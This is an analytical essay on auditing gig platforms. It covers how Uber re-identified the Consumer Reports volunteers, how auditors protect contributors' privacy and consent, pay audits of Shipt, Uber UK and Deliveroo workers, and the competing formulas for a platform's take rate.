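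Uber's explanation that riders got a real discount on a temporarily raised price doesn't fit the article's clearest case so well. A rider called Tessa saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, while 40 others on the route saw between $65.93 and $65.99. A real discount would have had to cancel the price rise almost to the cent. Uber's other explanation is more plausible. Tessa's screen also showed the message "Fares lower than usual", and Uber says that a crossed-out price beside that message is a historical comparison, not a discount. If so, Tessa paid the normal price, as Consumer Reports also says. The remaining dispute is over whether customers would understand the crossed-out price as Uber intends, which can't be determined from screenshots of fares.

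Consumer Reports found that people who requested the same route within minutes of one another saw different final prices, sometimes very different ones. The test did not show that Uber or Lyft sets base fares according to who the rider is, and Consumer Reports says it isn't disputing the companies' denials. *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*, from Rep. Jayapal's office, nevertheless cites the test in a complaint about "surveillance pricing".

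Uber gave innocent reasons why prices could differ but did not show that they explained these differences. It had matched the volunteers to its own records, so it could compare the exact time and location of each request with the price the volunteer saw. The correction mentions only the three user errors. Uber had a strong incentive to find more, so the remaining Uber prices are probably accurate copies of what people saw. The correction mentions no such check of the Lyft prices.

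The results of Consumer Reports' earlier test of Instacart, a grocery delivery app, had fewer alternative explanations. Volunteers checked the same products at the same store at the same time, and Kravitz says that one bunch of bananas had five different prices. Driver supply and traffic can't easily explain that difference. Consumer Reports concluded that software was sorting customers into groups and showing them different prices. According to Kravitz, Instacart stopped the price tests immediately after publication.

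## Protecting contributors and other people in the data

On 25 June 2026, Uber told Consumer Reports that it had used anonymised data from the ride-price test to identify the volunteers. Derek Kravitz, the reporter, later told The Capitol Forum that the company had identified all 174. Before sharing the data, Consumer Reports had removed names, phone numbers and some information about routes. The volunteers in the online tests had not bought the rides, so Uber had no receipts to search. According to Kravitz, Uber used its records of what people had viewed and typed in the app.

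Nine days earlier, Uber had said it could not match the data with its own databases. It had received a code for each rider, the city, the prices before and after any discount, and details of the discount, grouped by start and destination. It had not received the times or exact locations of the requests. The published correction doesn't explain what changed. Uber may have had more data to match after publication, because Consumer Reports released its data on GitHub, a public site for code and data, and its article gave the exact minute of some tests.

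### How a platform can undo anonymity

Removing names protects contributors fairly well from strangers, who have little to compare the records with. But the platform logs every request and the account that made it. If an auditor releases the route, time and price of a ride, the platform can search its log for that combination, which often matches only one account.

Suppose Dana drove from the harbour to the airport at 5:47 p.m. and earned $21.60. The platform's log has eight trips on that route between 5 and 6 p.m. that day. Three paid $21.60, and two others also paid between $20 and $25.

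| What the auditor publishes | Trips in the log that fit | What an outside checker can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| 5:47 p.m., $21.60 | 1 | Nothing lost |
| 5 to 6 p.m., $21.60 | 3 | Whether pay changed during the hour |
| 5 to 6 p.m., $20 to $25 | 5 | Differences in pay within the $5 band |
| A month's average for at least ten drivers | No single trip | Errors in one trip, or one driver's effect on the result |

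If Consumer Reports had released only averages, nobody outside the organization could have noticed that one volunteer's prices were too high on five routes.

Rounding protects people much less if a code shows which records belong to the same person. Say the platform has 10,000 drivers in the city, and each of Dana's rounded trips fits one driver in 200. If the trips are unrelated, the expected number of other drivers who fit two of them is about 10,000 / 200² = 0.25. For three trips it is 10,000 / 200³ = 0.00125, so the platform can be almost certain that it has found Dana. Real drivers share habits, which makes chance matches more common, so the platform would need a few more trips to be as certain. The data that Consumer Reports shared had such codes, and each volunteer had priced several routes.

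The auditor could give every trip its own code. But then outsiders couldn't compare each driver's pay before and after a new rule or check whether a few drivers supplied most of the trips.

Averages can also reveal individuals if the group is small. In the Shipt tool, Calacci and Pentland showed a worker the average pay for a metropolitan area only if at least ten other workers had registered there. A minimum like this isn't enough if the auditor updates the average every time someone joins. For example, if ten equally weighted workers average $15.00 per order and an eleventh raises the average to $15.20, the newcomer averages 11 × $15.20 − 10 × $15.00 = $17.20. The auditor can prevent this by waiting for several newcomers before each update.

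Uber complained that Consumer Reports had declined to share its full data. Kravitz told The Capitol Forum that he wanted companies to have enough to give a substantive answer, but he also had to explain to the volunteers that Uber had identified them. Both concerns are reasonable. An independent statistician could check the full records on the auditor's own computer, under a confidentiality agreement, without the platform seeing them. But the statistician would have missed the mistaken Florida location, because finding it required Uber's log. For a test with riders, it may be best to ask volunteers in advance whether the auditor can share their records with the company. Drivers have more to lose, so they should not have to agree to sharing in order to take part.

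### Retaliation and court orders

Kravitz said in July that he had heard no reports of Uber punishing drivers from the in-person test in Portland, some of whom had agreed to appear in the article. That is somewhat reassuring, but punishing them would have brought Uber more bad publicity, a protection that drivers in a small, little-known audit don't have.

The design of *FairFare* changed because drivers feared losing their accounts. In the first plan, drivers would display a flyer with a QR code, which passengers could scan to enter the price they had paid. Drivers would enter their pay for the same trip on a phone, and the researchers would match the two entries by code and time to calculate the take rate. Union members rejected this plan because a passenger might complain that the driver had discussed pay, or that the flyer broke Uber's rule against third-party advertising. Organisers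 said that drivers had already lost accounts over conversations with passengers about fares.

Argyle, the payroll-data company that the researchers used instead, collects the prices without involving passengers. Under its terms, it can pass a worker's data only to partners the worker has approved. It also states in the terms that it has "no relationship" with sources such as Uber, so it has no contractual duty to tell them who has taken part. This protection is useful, but a court could still order Argyle or the researchers to name contributors.

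An auditor can reduce the risk from court orders by deleting names as soon as the audit no longer needs them. The deletion schedule should be in place from the start, because destroying records once a lawsuit is likely can bring legal penalties.

Access requests offer even less secrecy, since the platform has to know whose data to send. Uber could tell which drivers had made requests through Worker Info Exchange, even if it couldn't tell which of them were in the audit by Binns and colleagues. Auditors should explain this before drivers sign anything, because a driver could easily take "We will remove your name", though true, to mean that Uber won't find out about the request.

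### Safeguards in storage

Before analysing the drivers' data, Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford signed a data transfer agreement with Worker Info Exchange, obtained approval from the university's ethics committee and carried out a data protection impact assessment. This assessment is a written analysis of how a project could harm the people in its data and how to prevent that harm. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk.

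Only a senior member of staff could use the laptop that processed Uber's files in Worker Info Exchange's office. The researchers analysed a version on Oxford's own systems that left out names, email addresses and other sensitive fields. They hashed each driver's number, which replaced it with a code that is hard to turn back into the number. The same number always produces the same code, so the researchers could group a driver's trips without knowing who the driver was. Worker Info Exchange could still trace the code to a driver who needed help.

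Hashing drivers' ID numbers doesn't necessarily hide the drivers from Uber, which issued the numbers. If Uber obtained the hashed data and knew the function, it could hash every driver's number and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent this, but Uber could still try to identify drivers from distinctive trips. Under the GDPR, data that someone can trace back to a driver in this way remain personal data.

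*FairFare* keeps names, contact details and account numbers in a separate table from trips and earnings. Drivers can see only their own records, and only the research team has the key that opens everyone's. Someone who stole just the trip table would get no names, but might still recognise a driver from where and when that driver worked. Drivers can also ask the team to delete their data, which the team first did by hand and later automated. Deletion protects a driver from later leaks and new uses of the data, but can't remove their trips from an average already published.

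The Shipt project had to give organisers access too. The links for exporting data expired after a few hours, and the password for creating a link changed daily. These measures limit the damage if someone forwards a link, but not if they forward the downloaded file.

Removing sensitive data before upload is even safer. Port does this with export files, and a ride-hailing study at Princeton University does it with Uber and Lyft histories. Contributors select the file they downloaded from the company, and the study's website anonymises it and shows them a preview of what it will send. The study also collects screenshots, which are harder to filter because a name or address can appear anywhere in the picture.

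Princeton University says the study's browser extension does not collect data such as passwords, payment information, private messages or full browsing histories. The researchers promise to keep the data they do collect only as long as the study needs it. A fixed deletion date would be easier for contributors to enforce, because researchers can always decide that the study needs the data for longer.

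### Consent to files few people have read

Few drivers will read all the files in Uber's response to an access request, and even someone who does may not understand them. Such files can also contain information people don't expect. In an earlier Consumer Reports investigation that Kravitz described to The Capitol Forum, several volunteers used an Oregon law to obtain their profiles from Kroger, an American grocery chain. The profiles contained guesses about their race, household income and likelihood of buying a car, and many of the guesses were wrong. A customer who agrees to share "my shopping records" probably doesn't realize that this could include such guesses.

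On a strict view of informed consent, people can only agree to share what they understand. An auditor who accepts this should ask for a few named fields and let contributors inspect them. Worker Info Exchange relies on broader consent. Drivers sign an affidavit that lets it request and receive their data for advocacy and research, including files whose contents they can't know in advance. This is practical because the organisation can use the same files to help a driver challenge a deactivation or to investigate an unexpected pattern.

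Broad consent makes sense for an organisation that acts for the driver, much as a client gives a lawyer all their papers. It is harder to defend for a research team with one question about pay. The team should collect only the fields it needs and ask drivers for consent again before using them for something else.

### Friends and customers who never agreed

A driver's trip history also records where passengers live and when they leave home. In a 2021 case over access requests, Uber said that protecting passengers' privacy might prevent it from giving drivers their full location data. Calacci and Pentland respond that drivers could have recorded the same routes on their own phones. This is a good reason to let drivers have the data, but it doesn't justify giving a university a list of passengers' addresses or publishing one.

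Facebook cited privacy when it blocked NYU's ad audit, and platforms also cite it when they oppose laws that would make them disclose data. The Worker's Algorithm Observatory (2024), a research group at Princeton, replies that methods exist to protect privacy. The methods that work depend on the audit. A pay audit can replace addresses with districts and merge districts that have only a few trips a day. An audit of recommendations can usually discard comments and private messages.

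If everyone in the data had to consent, hardly anyone could audit a social media feed, because a feed consists mostly of other people's posts. Platforms could also block any study by objecting on their users' behalf. But a contributor's friend who never heard of the audit can't withdraw from it, so the auditor has a stronger duty to remove the friend's data than the contributor's. If the audit's question depends on what friends wrote in private, the auditor needs their consent too.

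### Payment and unpaid work

Researchers are usually paid for their work on an audit, and contributors do some of the work too. Suppose a Shipt worker has 300 past orders and can fit four on each screenshot. Sending 75 screenshots at 20 seconds each would take 25 minutes, which is worth $6.25 at $15 an hour. Searching for a missing week or correcting a misread order would take more time.

Calacci and Pentland offered information instead of money. Workers received pay statistics after contributing ten orders. The researchers described these statistics as "compensation", but did not record how often workers asked for them. Almost half the workers sent all their orders in a single day, so it is unclear how many found the statistics useful enough to come back. The Colorado organisers behind *FairFare* expected drivers to benefit mainly from better laws, which help every driver in the state, including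 those who contributed no data and took no risk.

A large payment may persuade contributors who are short of cash to share data they would prefer to keep private, and it attracts false submissions. Sending payments may also create another list of names for the auditor to protect. Volunteers in a union campaign may see their contribution as part of organising and not want a fee.

A university team with a budget should normally pay contributors for their time. A flat amount works better than a payment per trip, which would reward people for sending more data than the audit needs. Contributors who later withdraw should keep the money, or they may feel unable to leave.

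### Who decides how to use the data later

An insurer might offer to buy the drivers' pooled records, or a regulator might ask for them. A driver may approve of one use and object strongly to the other. Calacci and Pentland acknowledge that workers did not "own" the data in the Shipt tool, and that the researchers held it under a conventional research arrangement. Binns and colleagues call for infrastructure that contributors govern together, so they can help decide how researchers handle the data and act on the findings.

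Individual rights of access and deletion don't settle how pooled data should be used, because the data's value comes from combining many people's records. If most drivers want to give their records to a regulator and a few refuse, the auditor can exclude the records of those few. But it's hard to shield them from the effects of the audit, since a new pay rule based on the other drivers' records would apply to them too.

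Contributors should therefore have a collective say over new uses of their data, but not over whether the auditor publishes the original result. If they could vote to suppress findings they disliked, readers would have little reason to trust the ones that were published. *FairFare*'s organisers, for example, would have preferred a higher take rate than the data showed.

University researchers generally need approval from an ethics board, which can require clear consent and secure storage. Calacci and Pentland point out that these rules no longer apply when organisers run a research tool themselves. American federal research rules explicitly exclude journalism. Unions in the EU still have to follow the GDPR, which gives extra protection to data revealing union membership, so even a list of contributors may be sensitive. The GDPR applies to newsrooms too, but national laws give journalists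 exemptions.

Unions and newsrooms don't need approval from a university-style ethics board, but they should adopt its basic protections, including written consent, limited access and a second person who reviews the risks before collection starts. A leaked trip history harms a driver just as much whether it came from a university or a union. Requiring a board's approval, however, could delay an urgent investigation, and a union's members can already vote out leaders who misuse their data. Journalists also have their own duties. Kravitz compared his responsibility to the drivers with a reporter's relationship with a source, and said the possibility of deactivation was one of his biggest concerns.

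### Data trusts and cooperatives

Driver's Seat was the best-known attempt to give American gig workers lasting control of their pooled data. Founded in 2019, it was a cooperative, an organisation that its members own and run. Its free app logged drivers' time, miles and pay, and showed them which platforms were paying best. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave it a grant, users could become members, share in any profits and serve on an elected board. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that the cooperative sold aggregate data and analysis to city governments.

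Labour groups and academics also used the data. University of Colorado Boulder's *New Study Reveals Conditions among Colorado Rideshare Drivers* describes how researchers combined trip records from the app with a survey of more than 300 drivers to estimate their earnings after expenses. The cooperative worked well for this purpose because the app tracked miles and time between jobs, which a platform's pay history might leave out.

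The business was less successful. By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat with ten members and in a phase of "Reflection and introspection". The entry described its achievements in the past tense and named funding and competition for market share as challenges, but did not record a formal closure.

Calacci and Pentland pointed out in 2022 that a data cooperative that owes its members dividends has to make a profit from their data, which can conflict with protecting them. The DRK Foundation said that state and local governments could use the data from Driver's Seat for planning, policy and enforcement. Drivers may be happy to help a city plan a pick-up zone but not to help it find out who stops illegally. Aggregating the data reduces that risk for individuals, but a city could still send more inspectors to the streets where drivers stop most.

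In a data trust, trustees manage the records and must act in the contributors' interests. A trust doesn't have to pay dividends, so it has less reason to sell anything, but someone still has to fund the storage and the trustees' time. Calacci and Pentland suggest trusts as an alternative to cooperatives but did not test one.

For a single audit with 400 drivers, setting up either would probably cost more than it is worth. Dana and the other contributors could instead sign an agreement with the auditor. It would create a small elected committee to approve new uses of the data and set dates for deleting the names and the trip records. The agreement should also require deletion if the organisation holding the data shuts down early. Otherwise its creditors may try to sell the records to recover their money.

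## Auditing gig workers' pay

Shipt's grocery shoppers and Uber's British drivers both complained that a new algorithm had cut their pay. At Shipt, auditors could calculate what each order would have paid under the old rule. The Uber auditors had data on nearly 300 times as many jobs but no old pay rule to apply to them, so their audit is much better evidence of how drivers' pay changed than of why it changed.

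### Repricing Shipt's orders

Calacci and Pentland used Shipt's old pay rule, $5 plus 7.5 percent of the order's value, both to identify orders paid under the new formula and to measure the difference in pay. If an order paid any other amount, they classified it as paid under the new formula. For example, a $187.55 order paid $14.00 instead of the $19.07 due under the old rule, so they counted it as a new-formula order with a pay cut of $5.07.

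With this method, a misread screenshot can look like a pay cut. Suppose a worker delivers an order worth $146.67 and receives $16.00, the amount due under the old rule. If the software drops a digit and reads $6.00, the order appears to have been paid under the new rule, with a $10 cut. For a worker who sent in ten orders, this mistake lowers measured average pay by $1 an order.

To catch such errors, Calacci and Pentland kept only orders whose total payment equalled the base pay plus the tip. If the worker in the example got a $4 tip, the screenshot would show a total of $20, but the misread base pay of $6 plus the tip would make only $10, so the order would be excluded. They also excluded orders worth more than $500, orders that paid more than $55 before tips, and workers with fewer than ten orders. This left 5,271 orders from 140 workers, including 3,119 orders paid under the new formula.

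The check on totals can't detect a mistake in the order's value. If the software reads $146.67 as $46.67, the old rule gives only $8.50, and the worker seems to have gained $7.50. Such a mistake can hide a pay cut. The $55 limit could also remove genuine pay rises, because the old rule never paid more than $42.50 for an order of up to $500. An auditor repeating the study should manually check samples of both the apparent gains and the orders the limit removed.

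Calacci and Pentland compared what each new-rule order paid with what the old rule would have paid for it, and found that the average worker gained $0.57 an order. Comparing the raw averages, $13.58 for new-rule orders and $12.36 for old-rule orders, is misleading because the orders were different. About 41 percent of workers lost money under the new rule, and half of those lost at least 10 percent. The average can still rise if the other workers gain enough. For example, if two of five workers lose $1.20 an order and three gain $1.75, the average rises by $0.57.

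Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020) quotes a public statement in which Shipt said that average base pay was consistent overall and slightly higher in some markets. The audit supports that, but some workers still lost pay. Coworker.org, the workers' group that helped run the audit, published the findings two days before shoppers began a three-day boycott of the app.

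### Why the same workers kept losing

The same workers earned less under the new formula week after week. Coworker.org argued that if Shipt's algorithm were simply bad at estimating the effort an order takes, its errors would be spread evenly across workers. Calacci and Pentland thought something about the formula was penalising certain shoppers, though they found no pattern by state and had little other information about the workers.

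The formula could consistently pay some workers less than before even if it treated everyone the same. Shipt said that it accounted for mileage and shopping time as well as the order's value. Someone who mostly delivers expensive orders to nearby homes would have done well from a 7.5 percent commission but could earn less on almost every order under a formula that rewards effort. To test this, an auditor would need the distance and shopping time for each order to compare workers who did similar jobs.

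A software fault could also affect the same people repeatedly. During testing, workers with certain phones reported that the bot had misread their pay. Calacci and Pentland investigated each report and adjusted the software, so such errors probably explain few of the losses. Still, comparing results by phone model would have been a useful check.

Coworker.org's release, which drew on a slightly larger set of 213 workers, suggested that pay was getting worse. In the week of 7 October, over 60 percent of workers earned less than they would have under the old formula. The average payment had fallen by about 15 percent since Shipt moved everyone to the new one. The first figure covers only one week, but it is more informative because it accounts for the value of each order, whereas average pay can also fall when customers buy less.

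### Estimating hourly pay from delivery times

The organisers also wanted to know what Shipt's workers earned per hour, but the screenshots didn't show when workers started or stopped work. Calacci and Pentland therefore treated the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day as a shift. The average shift lasted 8.2 hours, and before tips, 35 percent of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage. In Ohio, where the minimum was $8.70 an hour, median pay under the new formula was $7.57. Shipt classed these workers as independent contractors, whom minimum wage laws don't generally cover.

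Calacci and Pentland call these estimates rough. Breaks and work for other apps count as Shipt time, which makes hourly pay look too low. But the time spent on the first order of the day isn't counted, which makes it look too high. If someone delivers at noon, 1, 2 and 3 p.m., and every order takes an hour, the method counts three hours for four hours' work. The estimates are good enough to show that low-paid days were common among these workers, but not whether a particular person earned $8 or $9 an hour.

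### Uber drivers' pay under two definitions of working time

Uber's files contained much better information on hours. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay by adding up the payments to a driver in a week, subtracting Uber's charges, and dividing by the hours worked. They did this under both the employment tribunal's definition of working time, which includes waiting, and Uber's, which covers only time on jobs. Neither version deducts fuel, insurance or the cost of the car.

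The table compares the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing in early 2023 with the year after, adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour on jobs | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Implied share of logged-in time spent on jobs | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

The last row follows from the first two, because:

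Pay per logged-in hour = pay per hour on jobs × share of logged-in time spent on jobs

The implied shares are approximate because they come from dividing averages across many drivers. But they suggest that most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more time waiting. If drivers had still spent 60 percent of their time on jobs, they would have earned about £21.50 per logged-in hour, a fall of about 70p instead of £3.14.

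Binns and colleagues also measured waiting time directly and found that it rose by more than an hour a week after 2022, while time on jobs stayed roughly constant. In most months from 2023 onwards, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. The table implies a bigger increase for someone working full time, since a driver with 24 hours of jobs a week would have gone from 40 logged-in hours to about 45. The two calculations cover different periods, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

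Uber's definition works for checking whether jobs themselves pay less, but it is a poor guide to what a driver can expect from a day's work, because the hourly figure stays the same however long the driver waits. When demand slumped in 2020, pay fell sharply under the tribunal's definition but was steadier under Uber's. Uber pays nothing for waiting, so it can put more drivers on the road at little cost to itself, and only the tribunal's definition reflects what that costs the drivers. British tribunals have continued to count waiting time as work. In January 2025, one ruled that drivers for the private hire firm Addison Lee were working whenever they were logged on, according to Sharp's report for the Trades Union Congress, *The human price of dynamic pay*.

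### The 114 drivers with records from both years

The averages in the table cover partly different groups of drivers. Drivers who joined after the change tended to earn more per hour, which raised the later average. Binns and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 114 drivers who had monthly records throughout both years. These drivers' average earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Ninety-three of them were worse off and 21 were better off.

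The paper describes this 8 percent drop as larger than the one among all drivers, which it reports as 14 percent. It doesn't state whether the figures for the 114 are adjusted for inflation. If they aren't, the real fall was larger than 8 percent, which might explain the discrepancy.

A split as lopsided as 93 to 21 would almost never occur by chance if each driver were equally likely to gain or lose. But anything that affected most drivers that year could have caused it, including a rise in the number of drivers. Counting winners and losers between two earlier years, when the pay system didn't change, would show how unusual the split was.

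The study also reports growing inequality. The drivers who ended up better off and those who ended up worse off had earned similar amounts before the change. Their pay then diverged, and partly converged again in late 2024. The method itself produces some of this divergence, because sorting people by whether their pay rose or fell will make the two groups move apart even if the changes were random. A better test would compare the spread of hourly pay across all 114 drivers in the two years.

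Binns and colleagues looked for traits that might distinguish the two groups. Hours worked and years of experience did not clearly differ between them. The better-off drivers accepted more of the jobs they were offered, and Uber's share of their fares varied less, but neither difference was large.

### Could drivers still predict their pay?

Experienced drivers learn which trips are worth taking. To test whether that knowledge had lost its value, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, including its distance, duration, day and time. They trained each model on trips from one year and tested it on trips from another.

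They scored the models with R², which compares a model's errors with those from guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. A negative score means the model does worse than guessing the average.

| Trained on trips from | Tested on trips from | R² |
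|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

The second row is the study's main evidence that old knowledge stopped being useful. A score of −54 means that the model's squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. No driver would misjudge an ordinary trip so badly, so the score can't represent a driver's judgement. Errors of this size can occur when a variable changes its meaning or takes values that were absent from the model's training data. Binns and colleagues report that one fare field in Uber's files changed its meaning in February 2022 and apparently changed back when dynamic pricing began. Repeating the test with only distance, duration and time of day would show whether changes in the files had affected the score.

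Models trained on trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 well, and those trained on trips from 2019 did so for 2024, even though both training years were long before dynamic pricing. But when the researchers trained models on several years at once, most of those that used only trips from before 2023 predicted 2024 pay badly. Whether older trips helped therefore depended heavily on the choice of training years.

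Trips from 2023 predicted pay in 2024 very well, so pay under dynamic pricing follows a pattern. Binns and colleagues accept that drivers may gradually learn it. Sharp goes too far in saying that predictability "collapsed" and that workers could not anticipate their pay.

However, drivers may mean a different kind of unpredictability. Mehmet, a London driver whom Sharp interviewed, used to go out to earn a set amount and now feels that he is leaving it to fate. His weekly income depends on how many jobs Uber offers him as well as what each one pays, so it could be erratic even if a model predicted the pay for every trip. Measuring how much each driver's hourly pay varies from week to week would test his complaint more directly.

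### What caused the fall, and Uber's reply

The Shipt audit compares what Shipt paid for an order with what the old rule would have paid for the same order. Traffic, demand and the number of other workers affected that order, but they don't change what the old rule would have paid for it. The Uber audit compares two different years, and Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing because passenger demand, traffic, the size of the workforce and drivers' behaviour may also have changed.

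The size of the workforce is an especially serious problem because so much of the fall came from longer waits. Drivers at the researchers' workshop complained of an influx of new drivers, and one of them estimated that 10,000 had joined. If Uber had recruited them and kept the old pay system, waits would probably have grown anyway. But dynamic pricing may also have lengthened waits if higher fares put passengers off.

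The method used to audit Shipt could not have settled this, because it can't estimate what workers would have earned per hour under the old pay rule. It shows what that rule would have paid for the orders they completed, but not how many orders they would have received or how long they would have waited.

Uber's rollout might have allowed a better comparison. Dynamic pricing started in London in February 2023 and reached the rest of the UK by that summer. If hourly pay had fallen by £2 in London during the spring and by £1.50 in cities still on the old system, the new system would have caused about 50p of the London fall, provided nothing else changed in London alone. But Uber didn't announce the exact dates for each region, and most of the drivers in the sample worked in London.

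In a statement printed in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said that it did not recognise the figures. It said that its UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same period a year earlier, and that they received a weekly breakdown of their earnings. That total doesn't contradict the study, because total earnings can rise when there are more drivers or they work longer, even if each hour pays less. Khurram, another driver in Sharp's report, said that he had gone from ten hours a day to twelve. If he earned £160 a day before and after, his hourly pay would have fallen from £16 to £13.33. Uber has the records to publish hourly pay for all its UK drivers on both definitions, which would be a far stronger reply.

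MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026) reported in September that a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange had sued Uber in the Netherlands over automated decisions on pay and work. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, the claim relates to about 241,000 drivers, some of whom say that Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber rejects the allegations, saying that it doesn't adjust a trip's price to a driver's behaviour and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

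The Oxford study can't resolve that disagreement, because it compared what drivers earned, not what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has told investors that the company wants to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This sounds like personalised pay, but it could also mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them. Testing whether Uber personalises pay would require records of offers to many drivers, including those they declined.

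The lawsuit gives the study's partner a larger stake in how people interpret the findings. Litigation Finance Insider reports that a commercial funder, Innsworth Capital, has agreed to finance the claim. Binns and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone who suspects that the partner's stake affected the results can check the calculations.

### Delivery riders' pay

The same argument over waiting time arises in audits of delivery work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Deliveroo riders can earn as little as £2 an hour during shifts* (2021) used invoices that riders uploaded to a tool built by the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain. The invoices list when a rider logged in and out of each session and what they delivered in between. The Bureau checked and analysed almost 12,000 sessions from 318 riders, covering 34,000 hours.

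When all their logged-in time is counted, 56 percent of the riders averaged less than £10 an hour and 41 percent less than £8.72, then the minimum wage for people over 25. One cyclist in Yorkshire averaged £2 an hour over 180 hours. Deliveroo could legally pay these amounts because it treated riders as self-employed. The company counts only the time from when a rider accepts an order until they complete it, and said that on this basis riders earned more than the minimum wage.

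The two measures can give very different hourly rates. Reece Lloyd was logged in for almost six hours one evening in Newcastle and got one order, which paid £3.80, or about 65p for each hour he was logged in. If the delivery took him 20 minutes, Deliveroo's method would give £11.40 an hour.

Deliveroo objected that the sample was not representative and that being logged in is not the same as working, since riders can reject orders or work for another company at the same time. The sample was small, at under 1 percent of Deliveroo's 50,000 riders, and people who upload invoices to a union's tool may be unhappier than most. Counting only Deliveroo's pay can also understate what riders earn per hour. If a rider keeps two apps open for five hours and earns £30 from each, Deliveroo's invoice would suggest £6 an hour, but the rider made £12. Auditors can deal with this by asking for records from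 every app a person uses.

Deliveroo's evidence on rejected orders is weaker. It said riders reject almost half of orders at least once. But it can offer one order to several riders in turn, so the figure doesn't show how much of a typical rider's waiting is by choice.

The invoices also leave out sessions in which a rider got no orders, which makes hourly pay look too high. A rider who earns £32 in each of five four-hour sessions averages £8 an hour, but if there was also a sixth four-hour session with no orders, the true figure is £6.67. The Bureau's data therefore contain errors in both directions, and it isn't possible to tell from the invoices which is larger.

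Rodeo, an app that couriers use to track their work, has much more data. Its *Who cut fees in 2023?* (2024) estimated from millions of orders that Just Eat had cut average pay by 9 percent in 2023 and Uber by 2 percent. Rodeo left out Deliveroo, which it accused of fighting pay transparency. The Independent reported Rodeo's finding that pay per order at four companies fell by 0.3 to 6.1 percent in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. The Grocer's *While riders mount strikes, grocers are exposed to serious risks* cites a Rodeo estimate that couriers' pay had fallen by about 20 percent in real terms since 2021.

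These averages are precise for Rodeo's users because they cover millions of orders. But, as with Dana's trips, average pay per order can fall simply because orders are shorter, and riders may be no worse off if they complete more per hour. An audit of delivery pay should therefore report each order's fee and distance, and the number of orders per hour.

One Edinburgh rider recorded two of these measures. Drecksler (2026), in *Edinburgh delivery riders press Deliveroo, Uber Eats, and Just Eat*, summarises a Guardian report on a Deliveroo rider who had tracked his work since mid-2023. His average fee fell from £3.67 to £3.42 an order, while he continued to complete between 3.6 and 3.8 orders an hour. At 3.7 orders an hour, his hourly pay would have fallen 7 percent before inflation, from £13.58 to £12.65. Longer waits are unlikely to be the reason, since he was completing orders at the same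 rate. We can't tell from one rider how many others had the same experience, but the Workers' Observatory, the group of riders and academics he belongs to, could ask its other members to keep the same records.

Some recent assessments of gig work rate platforms without measuring pay. Fairwork (2026), a research project based at Oxford, used interviews with workers and published material to rate seven platforms in Germany, including Uber Eats, Wolt and Lieferando. Most failed to show that they provided fair pay. A platform can fail by not providing evidence, so a poor rating doesn't establish that its workers earned less than a particular amount.

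Regulators can avoid relying on volunteers by requiring platforms to report data. In New York City, five delivery apps must send the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) monthly data on the workers using their platforms, according to DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data Q4 2024*. The data covers workers who would never upload an invoice to a union, but the companies still prepare it.

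Unions have begun to ask for similar figures. In Slovenia, a union asked Wolt for couriers' average, median and quartile hourly earnings, broken down by delivery zone, vehicle, contract and time of day, in a request published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025). The quartiles matter because an average can rise while many workers earn less, as happened at Shipt. But quartiles from two different months wouldn't show whether the same couriers had stayed at the bottom, so the union would also need records that follow individual couriers over time.

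## Measuring the platform's share of the fare

Uber says that it keeps around 20 percent of the average American fare. Consumer Reports compared riders' receipts with drivers' and put the share that Uber and Lyft keep at 43 to 49.5 percent. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' rights group, estimates about 40 percent. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’* (2025) also describes a ride for which the passenger paid $72.75 and the driver got $24.82, leaving Uber with 66 percent. According to Mission Local's *As rideshare prices skyrocket, Uber and Lyft take a bigger bite* (2021), the news site Jalopnik examined 14,756 fares in 2019 and calculated that Uber kept 35 percent and Lyft 38 percent. Both companies disputed these figures but did not give Jalopnik data showing otherwise.

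Some of the spread reflects real differences between places and years. Much of the rest comes from differences in the formula, because companies and auditors disagree about what belongs in the fare, which costs count as the platform's own, and how to average across trips.

### One ride, several take rates

Suppose a passenger pays $34 for a ride with Dana, including a $4 tip. Dana gets the tip and $14 in pay. The city gets $2 in fees, insurance costs $6, and the platform has $8 left for its other costs and profit.

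| Formula | Platform's share | Fare | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except Dana's pay, ignoring the tip | $16 | $30 | 53% |
| The same, but without city fees | $14 | $28 | 50% |
| Without city fees, and with insurance taken out of the platform's share | $8 | $28 | 29% |
| As above, but with the tip added to the fare | $8 | $32 | 25% |

The platform doesn't keep the city's fees, so it makes sense to leave them out when measuring how the platform and driver split the rest. Adding the tip to the fare is hard to defend, because a larger tip would then lower the take rate even though the platform kept the same amount. The companies and their critics disagree most about whether to count insurance.

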